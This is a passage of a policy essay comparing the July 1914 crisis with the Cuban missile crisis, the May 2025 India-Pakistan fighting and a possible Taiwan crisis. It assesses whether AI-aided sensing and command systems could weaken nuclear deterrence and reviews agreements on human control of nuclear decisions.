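If governments knowingly accepted the risk of war, then hotlines and slower AI systems address a secondary cause. The Kaiser and the Tsar could reach each other by telegram within hours, but they had no settlement to discuss. Trachtenberg finds it "astonishing" how little thought any government gave to terms that would satisfy Austria and still respect Serbia's sovereignty.

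For Taiwan, this means that Beijing's and Washington's aims and fears matter more than how well they communicate. Westad's proposed compromise addresses those aims, since each side would know what the other will not do. Limits on automated weapons could prevent a clash that nobody ordered, but they would not help much if Beijing had decided that a blockade was worth a war, or if Washington had decided that breaking the blockade was worth one.

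If the danger of war makes leaders compromise, as Trachtenberg's account suggests, technical safeguards that make crises feel safe could also make leaders more stubborn. That is still not a reason to tolerate unreliable weapons, because a software fault that neither government knows about cannot push leaders to negotiate, as a visible risk may.

### Deliberate choices, false beliefs

Defenders of the analogy can reply that people make deliberate choices based on false beliefs, and that the leaders of 1914 had little time to correct theirs. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) describes Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a "calculated risk". Bethmann Hollweg backed an Austrian war against Serbia that he hoped would stay local, and he accepted the risk of a continental war because the crisis might also split Russia, France and Britain. On 18 July a senior official in the German Foreign Office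 was still counting on Russia's tendency to bluff. The gamble failed when Russia mobilised.

The chancellor saw the danger only when very little time was left. On 29 July Grey warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, and said that mediation could win Austria "every possible satisfaction". On 31 July he went further, saying that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would not fight on their side. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey had probably not even drafted that message when news of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin. Trachtenberg himself accepts that the argument that mobilisation prevented a settlement is "largely correct", as long as people remember that the threat of war had started the bargaining.

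Whether this reply works depends on what German leaders wanted. If they had known on 5 July that Russia would fight, and Jarausch is right, the blank cheque would have looked like a much worse bet and they might not have given it. If Copeland or Lieber is right, they would probably have gone ahead, because they preferred a continental war. If Russia had waited another two days before mobilising fully, Grey's offer would have overlapped with Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's pressure on Vienna. That might have produced a settlement, though Austria was already at war with Serbia and Bethmann Hollweg was still torn. His 3 a.m. telegram and Germany's poor preparation for a long war suggest a gamble more than a plan of conquest, so the reply is at least partly right.

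That leaves a weaker analogy, in which leaders take a risk on purpose, misjudge their rival, and find out too late to back down. AI could make this worse by giving them false confidence at the start or less time to reverse course at the end. A hotline or a pause in automated operations would then be most useful in the last few days, once leaders had seen their mistake and wanted a way out. But the pattern is not specific to 1914. Much of it also fits the Cuban Missile Crisis, where Khrushchev gambled on placing missiles in secret and misjudged Kennedy, but still had time to withdraw them. Analysts can therefore use the analogy to decide what to watch for, but not as evidence that war is likely.

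### Grey and the last Balkan crisis

An analogy can itself be one of the false beliefs. In 1912–13 Grey hosted a conference of ambassadors in London that helped keep the Balkan Wars from spreading to the great powers. Some historians think he relied on the same method in July 1914 and blame it for Britain's slow response. Ireland distracted most of the cabinet, but Grey recognised the danger early and still did very little for more than three weeks, proposing a conference after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. By this account he also tolerated Russian mobilisation, and even tacitly encouraged it, because he thought it would push the other powers to negotiate.

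In July 1914 Grey was counting on Germany to hold Austria back. The crisis looked like the one in 1913, with Austria and Serbia quarrelling again and the same great powers behind them. But Bethmann Hollweg, who had still wanted to restrain Austria in 1913, had now promised to support it.

Grey also followed the precedent of 1912 only in part. Britain had sharply warned Germany that December, after the chancellor spoke publicly of fighting for Austria, but in 1914 it gave no comparable warning until 29 July. An earlier one might not have worked, since the 1912 warning provoked the Kaiser into calling a meeting at which Moltke said that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Mombauer considers Grey's diplomacy peripheral to the outbreak of war. Grey never lost faith in the conference he had proposed, and said in 1915 that it would have settled the dispute within a fortnight.

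People who expect a Taiwan crisis to follow the popular version of 1914, in which war came by accident, might look for malfunctions and misunderstandings and miss a government that had quietly decided to risk war, as Vienna and Berlin did while their leaders went on holiday. *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War* warns that imperfect analogies can lead governments to act on "erroneous interpretations" and make peace harder to keep. If Washington assumed China was like imperial Germany and prepared for war, Beijing might read the preparations as a plan to attack.

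Kennedy's use of Tuchman in the Cuban Missile Crisis shows that even a disputed account of 1914 can help. But he also drew on the failure to stop aggression in the 1930s, the restraint shown over Suez and Hungary in 1956, and his own failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Those cases did not all support the same response, so he had to work out which parts of each applied.

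## The case that nuclear weapons prevent another 1914

If the leaders of 1914 chose to gamble, nuclear weapons are the most important difference between their crisis and a modern one, because they make losing worse. Joseph Nye makes this argument in *1914 Revisited?* (Project Syndicate, 2014). He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball that shows leaders what their world would look like after escalation. Nye thinks the rulers of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia might have been more prudent if they had foreseen that all three empires would be gone by the end of 1918. He says this foresight strongly influenced American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he expects it to influence American and Chinese leaders too.

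Graham Allison's 2014 essay *Could World War III be coming?*, reprinted in Quartz, lists seven similarities and seven differences between 1914 and the present. Nuclear weapons are one of the differences, but the belief that a great war would be self-defeating is one of the similarities. Before the war, a best-selling book by Norman Angell had argued that even the winner would lose more than it could gain.

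Moltke's forecast of ruin did not restrain him either, but he expected a long catastrophe that Germany might still win. *The 1914 Analogy*, a Cold War-era essay in American Heritage, adds that Europeans had learned from recent wars that quick, decisive victories brought gains. In a nuclear war the winner could lose its own cities within hours, a loss much harder to accept for the sake of a good outcome.

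### Why striking first loses its appeal

Thomas Schelling explained the danger of pressure to strike first with a story about a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other thinks the same. The pressure comes from the advantage of shooting first, so neither man would need to hurry if he could always shoot back after being shot.

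Nuclear states get this assurance from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose a country has 400 warheads spread among submarines, lorries and silos, and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them. The remaining twenty could still hit twenty of the attacker's cities, so the attacker gains very little by going first. The defender also has less reason to fire on a false alarm, because it can wait and still retaliate. In 1914, by contrast, Germany's generals thought a lead of a few days could decide the war.

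The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy it has no hope of defeating. Earlier, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's country, so the stronger side could protect itself by winning. If both sides have a secure second strike, neither can make itself safe through military superiority, so Jervis expected them to be cautious in crises and to avoid war with each other. A declining power also has less to fear from a rising one, which weakens its motive for preventive war.

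This reasoning depends on enough weapons surviving an attack, and AI-aided tracking of submarines and mobile missiles might make their survival less certain. It also applies only to nuclear attack, so commanders can still feel pressure to hit parked aircraft first with conventional missiles.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

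Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October closely fits Nye's argument. In the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he writes that only "lunatics or suicides" would start such a war, since each side would receive whatever it hurled at the other. He pictures the two leaders pulling on a rope with a "knot of war" in it, until the knot is too tight for anyone to untie. Khrushchev was bargaining, so the letter is not a plain record of what he felt. As a way out, he suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there.

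Kennedy had his own reasons for caution. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but by Allison's account Kennedy knew his decisions could quickly kill 100 million people. He also had Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* in mind. According to its publisher, the Library of America, he told his brother Robert he would not follow a course that let someone write a sequel called "The Missiles of October". General Maxwell Taylor recalled that Kennedy cited the book as evidence that generals tend to have a single solution, leaving politicians to choose between doing nothing and accepting an inflexible plan. Kennedy wished he could send a copy to every officer on every Navy ship, though he doubted they would read it. The prospect of nuclear war was reason enough to be careful, and Tuchman's book made him especially careful about his own armed forces.

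Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated slowly. A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4.43 p.m. on 26 October. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that Washington needed more than twelve hours to receive and decode one of his messages, which ran to about 3,000 words. A second letter contradicted the first, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted. Kennedy's reply left Washington at 8.05 p.m. on 27 October, about thirty-four hours after the messenger's visit (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, 1962). To save time, the White House also released the text to the press. When Khrushchev announced his answer by radio the next day, Kennedy replied to the broadcast because the official text had not arrived, as he explains in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's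 Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

The Kaiser and the Tsar exchanged telegrams in 1914 at least as quickly as Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged messages in 1962, so faster communication cannot explain why the later crisis ended in peace. Kennedy and Khrushchev had a settlement to discuss, and both feared what would happen without one.

Neither leader knew everything that might start the war they feared. Soviet warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). On 27 October an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, writes that the most senior officials did not know about most such flashpoints.

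That night American forces also confronted B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard, described the encounter in a 1997 account that the National Security Archive has published. The submarine had surfaced when an American aircraft switched on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were below, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them. The Archive notes that Arkhipov's account played down how close the captain came to firing the torpedo.

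The crisis led to the first arms control agreement between the two countries. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) reports that Washington proposed a direct link in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed on 20 June. The hotline opened on 30 August as a teletype line. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it was meant to reduce the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. Miller warns that a hotline only carries messages. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger used it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

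### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a false-flag operation. India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the rivers of the Indus basin, and two weeks later it attacked. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the fighting in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

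| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Shortly after 1 a.m. India hits nine sites that it calls terrorist camps, using cruise missiles, guided artillery and drones. Pakistan appears to shoot down several Indian aircraft. |
| 8 May | Overnight, Pakistani drones probe Indian air defences. In the morning India sends Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones against Pakistani air-defence radars. |
| 9 May | A second night of drone attacks ends. That evening the American vice-president, JD Vance, telephones the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a "dramatic escalation". |
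| 10 May, early hours | India strikes at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. |
| 10 May, afternoon | The two armies' directors of military operations agree a ceasefire at 3.30 p.m., to start at 5 p.m. |

Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call this conflict the worst direct violence between India and Pakistan since 1999. For the first time, India used cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, against Pakistan, and Pakistan used conventional ballistic missiles, the Fatah-I and Fatah-II, against India. Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died, many of them near the line that divides Kashmir.

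False reports made it harder to tell who had escalated. Pakistan denied its first drone attacks, so many Pakistanis saw India's response as fresh aggression. At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory, five of them in Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this and suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext or had misread signs of a coming attack. A rumour spread on social media that India had struck a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. Deepfakes showed Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026), a study based on thirty interviews with experts and former officials from both countries.

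India did strike Nur Khan, and that strike carried the greatest nuclear risk. The base is in the same military cantonment as the organisation that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not been aiming at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have taken the strike as a threat to its ability to command its arsenal. Hours later Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. By mid-morning the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

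American diplomacy helped end the fighting. On 8 May Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business", but new intelligence alarmed Washington the next day. Early on 10 May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief and apparently secured his agreement to seek a ceasefire. At 9.15 a.m. Indian time, Pakistan's director of military operations rang his Indian counterpart, who did not pick up. They spoke at 1.15 p.m. and settled the terms two hours later. India denies that the United States mediated.

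In the Stimson Center account, Pakistan seems to have agreed to stop fighting before it could have known what damage its missiles had done. Its leaders may have cared more about visibly hitting back than about the result. This is encouraging because it suggests that a government can stop without winning. But India and Pakistan could both call on a stronger outside power. If the United States and China were fighting each other, no outside party could intervene with the same influence.

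### The stability–instability paradox

India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other despite the fear of nuclear war, and that fear may even have made it easier to do so. According to the *stability–instability paradox*, countries that feel safe from all-out war are more willing to start smaller fights, because each expects the other to stop short of using nuclear weapons.

McClafferty uses a scheme by Mark Bell and Julia McDonald that sorts nuclear crises by how much a side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The paradox applies to crises where first use offers little gain and leaders can control escalation well. Crises with little to gain but poor control lead to brinkmanship, in which each side lets the shared danger grow and hopes the other will give way. A crisis with much to gain and poor control is a "firestorm", which is close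 to the popular picture of 1914.

The recent history of India and Pakistan fits the paradox fairly well. They fought a war in 1999, a year after both had demonstrated nuclear capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Conflict in Spring 2025*. India answered an attack in 2016 with raids across the Line of Control in Kashmir, and in 2019 both countries used air power. In 2025 they fired missiles deep into each other's territory. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to start where the 2025 one had stopped.

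Most Pakistani experts reject this description. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons against a large-scale Indian attack to leave no room for a conventional war. These experts argue that deterrence held in 2025 because Pakistan matched India without using nuclear weapons, while Indian analysts argue that India proved it could strike a nuclear state without serious consequences. Both governments may therefore take bigger risks in the next crisis.

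The record also supports a less worrying interpretation. India and Pakistan fought three wars before both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the 1971 war split Pakistan in two. In their 2025 conflict, neither army tried to seize territory. Nuclear weapons may have both encouraged the later clashes and kept them small, and there are too few cases to separate the two effects.

The Cuban missile crisis looks more like brinkmanship. Kennedy and Khrushchev were not confident that they could control a small fight, so they tried to avoid one, and Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strikes his generals wanted. But the paradox may explain why Khrushchev sent the missiles in the first place. He sent them in secret, presumably hoping that Kennedy would think them too dangerous to remove by force.

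A crisis over Taiwan could start like the one between India and Pakistan and become more like the Cuban missile crisis. If the Chinese government felt sure it could avoid nuclear war, it might judge a blockade safe, then find that it could not control what happened when ships collided.

### Do allies still drag each other in?

The chain that Moltke traced from Serbia to France depended on promises on both sides. In East Asia today, most such promises are American. Allison observed in 2014 that the United States had many allies there and China few. The United States has a treaty commitment to defend Japan, whereas China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea. A clash between China and Japan could bring in the United States, but no treaty obliges Russia to join China as France was obliged to join Russia.

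A war is therefore less likely to spread from country to country as it did in 1914. But even one country drawing in another would be disastrous if it brought the United States and China into the same war.

A nuclear patron has a strong reason to restrain its allies, because fighting for them would put its own cities at risk. When Khrushchev offered Kennedy terms during the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote that he was "not speaking for Fidel Castro", Cuba's leader. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States backed Israel and the Soviet Union backed the Arab states. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages during the war, and President Lyndon Johnson used his to try to show that he too wanted to restrain the Israelis.

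That war still nearly drew in the patrons. In Miller's account, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Johnson's assurances did not match what Israel was doing in Syria. On 10 June he threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson sent the American Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast in response. The crisis passed partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted and was ready to stop, a decision neither patron had made for it.

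Allies may doubt that Washington would risk an American city for theirs, so the United States keeps forces on their territory to make its guarantees believable. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack the American bases in Japan at the start, killing Americans before the president had decided whether to fight. Guarantees backed by these forces are harder for Beijing to misjudge, but they leave Washington less freedom to stay out if deterrence fails.

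### Was it luck?

Miller attributes the escape from nuclear war in 1962 to a combination of deft handling and "dumb luck". Sceptics of deterrence go further and say that the absence of nuclear war proves little, because it could easily have been avoided even if deterrence were unreliable. If each serious crisis carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through ten without one would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A clean record would therefore be quite likely even if every crisis had been extremely dangerous.

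Defenders of deterrence can reply that nuclear states have rarely fought each other even with conventional weapons. Great powers fought each other repeatedly before 1945. Clary counts only three cases since then of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. All three stayed limited. Chance alone is a poor explanation for so much restraint. Some of what looks like luck may also have been fear among people further down the chain of command. Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the Soviet warheads in Cuba, said that using even the smaller ones would have been "the beginning of the end".

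This reply is convincing about deliberate decisions, which matter a great deal if 1914 was a deliberate gamble, but it is much weaker about accidents. A captain blinded by searchlights may act before he has time to be afraid. In 2022 India launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake, and it did not lead to fighting because the two countries were at peace. McClafferty thinks the same mistake in May 2025 could have looked like an attack and provoked immediate retaliation. If nuclear weapons make small clashes more common, there will also be more occasions when such a mistake could start a war.

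## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons discourage a first strike only while each side is confident that enough of its weapons would survive to hit back. A government that could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have a far bigger advantage than the head start over Russia that Germany's generals counted on in 1914, and the rival would know it.

Strategists use *counterforce* to mean an attack on nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than on cities. Concern about such attacks predates the present AI boom. Keir Lieber, the political scientist who thinks Germany went to war in 1914 aware of the risks, and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they renewed the warning in 2023. Governments protect their nuclear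 weapons mainly by shielding them with concrete or hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles had made concrete largely ineffective and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide.

Accuracy could also make an attack easier to contemplate. A warhead that lands within metres of a silo can be small and cause little fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Lieber and Press on accuracy and suggests that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people, rather than the tens of millions Cold War planners expected. But accuracy helps only against targets whose exact position the attacker knows, and many of the most important weapons keep moving.

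### How a disarming strike would work

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a Foreign Affairs essay on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction. They think it probably won't, but in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global risks, they explained how it might.

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large lorries that move between hiding places, often at night or under cloud. A search for them would start with satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals, which probably already give the United States more data than its analysts can read. Engineers could train software on photographs of the launchers, which China parades through Beijing, and use it to search all this data at once. The software might pick out a likely launcher by matching a faint radar image with a radio signal from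 the same valley, even if neither would be strong evidence alone.

The attacker then has to follow each mobile launcher until a warhead arrives. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China. In that time, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the last sighting is ten minutes old when the warhead lands, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. These are upper limits, because launchers mostly keep to roads. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area lets a limited stock of warheads cover more launchers. Such a bombardment would also kill many more people than a precise strike on silos.

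Submarines are a harder target, and by Winter-Levy's count a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Software might combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for faint wakes on the surface. Pimpale also proposes satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea and could, in clear weather, reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Satellites would see a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to track it.

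The attacker would also try to slow retaliation. Many nuclear states plan to *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. AI-assisted hacking might blind those sensors or delay the order to fire. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, though perhaps only by buying time for the rest of the attack. Missile defences would have to stop whatever the other side still launched.

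Pimpale argues that all this has been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. Defence is a losing strategy when it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and imagines a country with $100,000 interceptors facing a lagging rival whose missiles still cost $1 million.

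A tenfold cut would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile, and Pimpale's cost data don't quite support a cut that large. The data come from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration take up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Cheaper parts would help, since some cost far more to design and test than to build, but a tenfold saving would also require much cheaper materials and factory work.

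### Hiding, deceiving and the missing rehearsal

Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and the ocean distorts that sound and masks it with background noise, which is growing as commercial shipping increases. Submarines are also getting quieter, and Winter-Levy says they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. Exposing submarines in even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay at sea for long. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another twenty years.

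The Cold War is a little less reassuring. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It could never have destroyed them all at once, but Moscow was slow to adapt, which suggests that a country can go years without realising how vulnerable it is.

Defenders have cheap ways to respond. They can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Driving launchers twice as fast quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side looking for them, because it can improve deception as well as detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*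 quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

Geist also thinks that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy hesitates to make that claim, and predictions about what computers will never do deserve some skepticism. Missing information is a firmer limit, because a program can't recover a signal that the sensors didn't pick up.

The political scientist James Fearon makes the broadest case against a disarming strike in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the same day, and nobody could test them together beforehand. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it, but a full practice attack on China's submarines or command networks might look like a real one. Simulations depend on knowledge of systems that China keeps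 secret. If an adviser told the president that AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, the president would have no way to check.

Cutting off an enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order them to fire if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership was gone. A country that lost faith in its missiles could also find other ways to deliver a bomb, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing. Fearon passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could shelter in lakes such as Superior or Baikal.

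### A hundred launchers

An attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying each mobile launcher to have a good chance of destroying them all. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
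|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | about 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 90% |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, which would be astonishing against vehicles built to hide, the attacker would more likely than not face at least one surviving launcher. This calculation leaves out the submarines and silos.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software to find every launcher. In an extreme case, the whole system works perfectly nine times out of ten and fails completely the tenth, perhaps because the defender has found a decoy that works against it. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, and ten of the 100 survive on average. But the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent, and the chance that all 100 survive is 10 per cent.

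When failures are shared, both a perfect strike and a catastrophe for the attacker can be much more likely than the table shows. Without a rehearsal, the attacker could not know which would happen or how likely each was.

People also disagree about whether an attack that left ten surviving missiles would count as a failure. Most academic specialists think that even a few surviving missiles would do so much damage that the attack would be senseless. The United States has long favoured *damage limitation*, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The academics seem right about what a sane leader would choose in peacetime. But Chinese planners have to reckon with the American policy, under which even an imperfect strike might look worthwhile in a desperate moment.

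### How fear alone could restore first-mover pressure

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence even without giving any state the ability to disarm a rival. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, both contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warn that a state might attack because it believed a rival was close to being able to disarm it.

Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese generals tell their leader that American software may now be tracking most of China's mobile launchers. They can't be sure, because they could see a new fleet of satellites but would see almost no sign of better analysis of pictures the United States already collects. If they do nothing and the fear is justified, they could lose most of the force. So they scatter the launchers, raise the alert level, and perhaps allow local commanders to fire if they lose contact with Beijing.

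American satellites detect China's launchers leaving their bases. Officials in Washington now wonder whether China is about to fire, and those who favour a damage-limiting strike point out that the strike will be harder in an hour. Even if the software never worked, both governments have a reason to hurry, like Schelling's householder and burglar.

China would still have a strong reason not to fire nuclear weapons first, because American submarines could retaliate. It is more likely to feel pressure to attack satellites. Destroying or dazzling some of them would open gaps in coverage that launchers could move through, and Lalwani lists this among the defender's options, though a provocative one. If the same satellites also watched for missile launches, Washington might mistake the attack for the beginning of a nuclear strike, and China would have escalated the crisis inadvertently.

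Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely even if the technology improves, and worries more about this kind of mutual fear in an intense crisis. That emphasis seems right. Such fear is also closer to the pressure on mobilising armies in 1914 than a surprise attack in peacetime would be.

The danger grows when one country's AI improves faster than its rival can adapt. The usual remedies carry risks too. A launcher that drives faster is more likely to crash, and a commander authorized in advance to fire can make a mistake that Beijing or Washington would have caught. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning well before anyone completes the satellites and interceptors they fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, can affect how much risk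 countries accept when they put AI into their own nuclear systems.

### AI in warning and command

Nuclear command and control in the United States includes more than 150 separate systems, from infrared satellites to underground command posts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five tasks they perform: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. AI could change most of these tasks without making the decision itself.

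Accounts differ on how far this has gone. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. A year later, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Kimball names no particular system, so it is hard to tell how much had changed. But the move toward greater use of AI was already fairly clear in March 2025, when General Anthony Cotton, head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, under human authority.

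Shanahan worries most about AI that reaches nuclear decisions indirectly. For example, an image-recognition program used for ordinary surveillance might mislabel a convoy as missile launchers. If an analyst then asks a language model to summarise the day's reports, the summary might state the doubtful label as fact. By the time the claim reaches the president, nobody in the room may know that it came partly from software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it less likely that anyone will ask where the claim came from.

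Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would help, but it would not show whether an assessment is correct. An enemy could also corrupt the data behind an assessment. Many experts, including former military officials, fear that such "poisoning" could lead to a hasty launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

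AI might also make missile warning more reliable. More consistent detection could help officers recognise a false alarm like the one in 1983, when a Soviet system showed American missiles that did not exist. Shanahan accepts this possibility but thinks the risks outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens the time for a nuclear decision or reduces the human role in it. A government could use better warning to give its leaders more time to decide, or to justify a faster launch.

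### The 2024 statement on human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was not binding and included no way to check whether either side kept it.

Neither the United States nor China backed a broader version at the United Nations a year later. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. The United Nations says the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command and communications systems themselves, not just of the decision to fire, so the votes don't prove that either country had abandoned the 2024 statement. In 2022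 the United States, Britain and France had themselves promised human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI, and a channel for incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define what would count as an incident.

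Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries only the American account, and Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement, but "involvement" is weaker than "control".

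Both countries could keep these promises while using AI to hunt each other's launchers. A president could make the final decision personally and still have only minutes to judge a warning that software had helped to produce. Kimball's proposal that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation would address the time pressure more directly, because leaders who can wait have time to ask where a warning came from. But a government that fears its weapons won't survive will find it hard to wait. By Kimball's account, Washington also had not engaged constructively with Beijing or Moscow on nuclear weapons by September 2026.

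## Do satellites and better intelligence make crises safer?

Sensors that might help an attacker find nuclear launchers also show a government whether its rival's army is moving. In 1914, governments had to learn this largely from people travelling by train.

### What governments could see in July 1914

Most of the great powers had permanent military intelligence services by 1914, and Debruyne (2014), in *Espionage*, describes how they divided the work. The German army's service, Abteilung IIIb, had one section for Russia and another for France, but neglected Britain and left it to the navy. Britain's own secret service was five years old, had little money and mainly watched German shipyards. Military attachés were supposed to report only what they could learn openly, though many recruited agents in neighbouring countries. Russia had done best, buying military documents from Alfred Redl,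 the deputy head of Austro-Hungarian intelligence, from 1907 until the police caught him in 1913.

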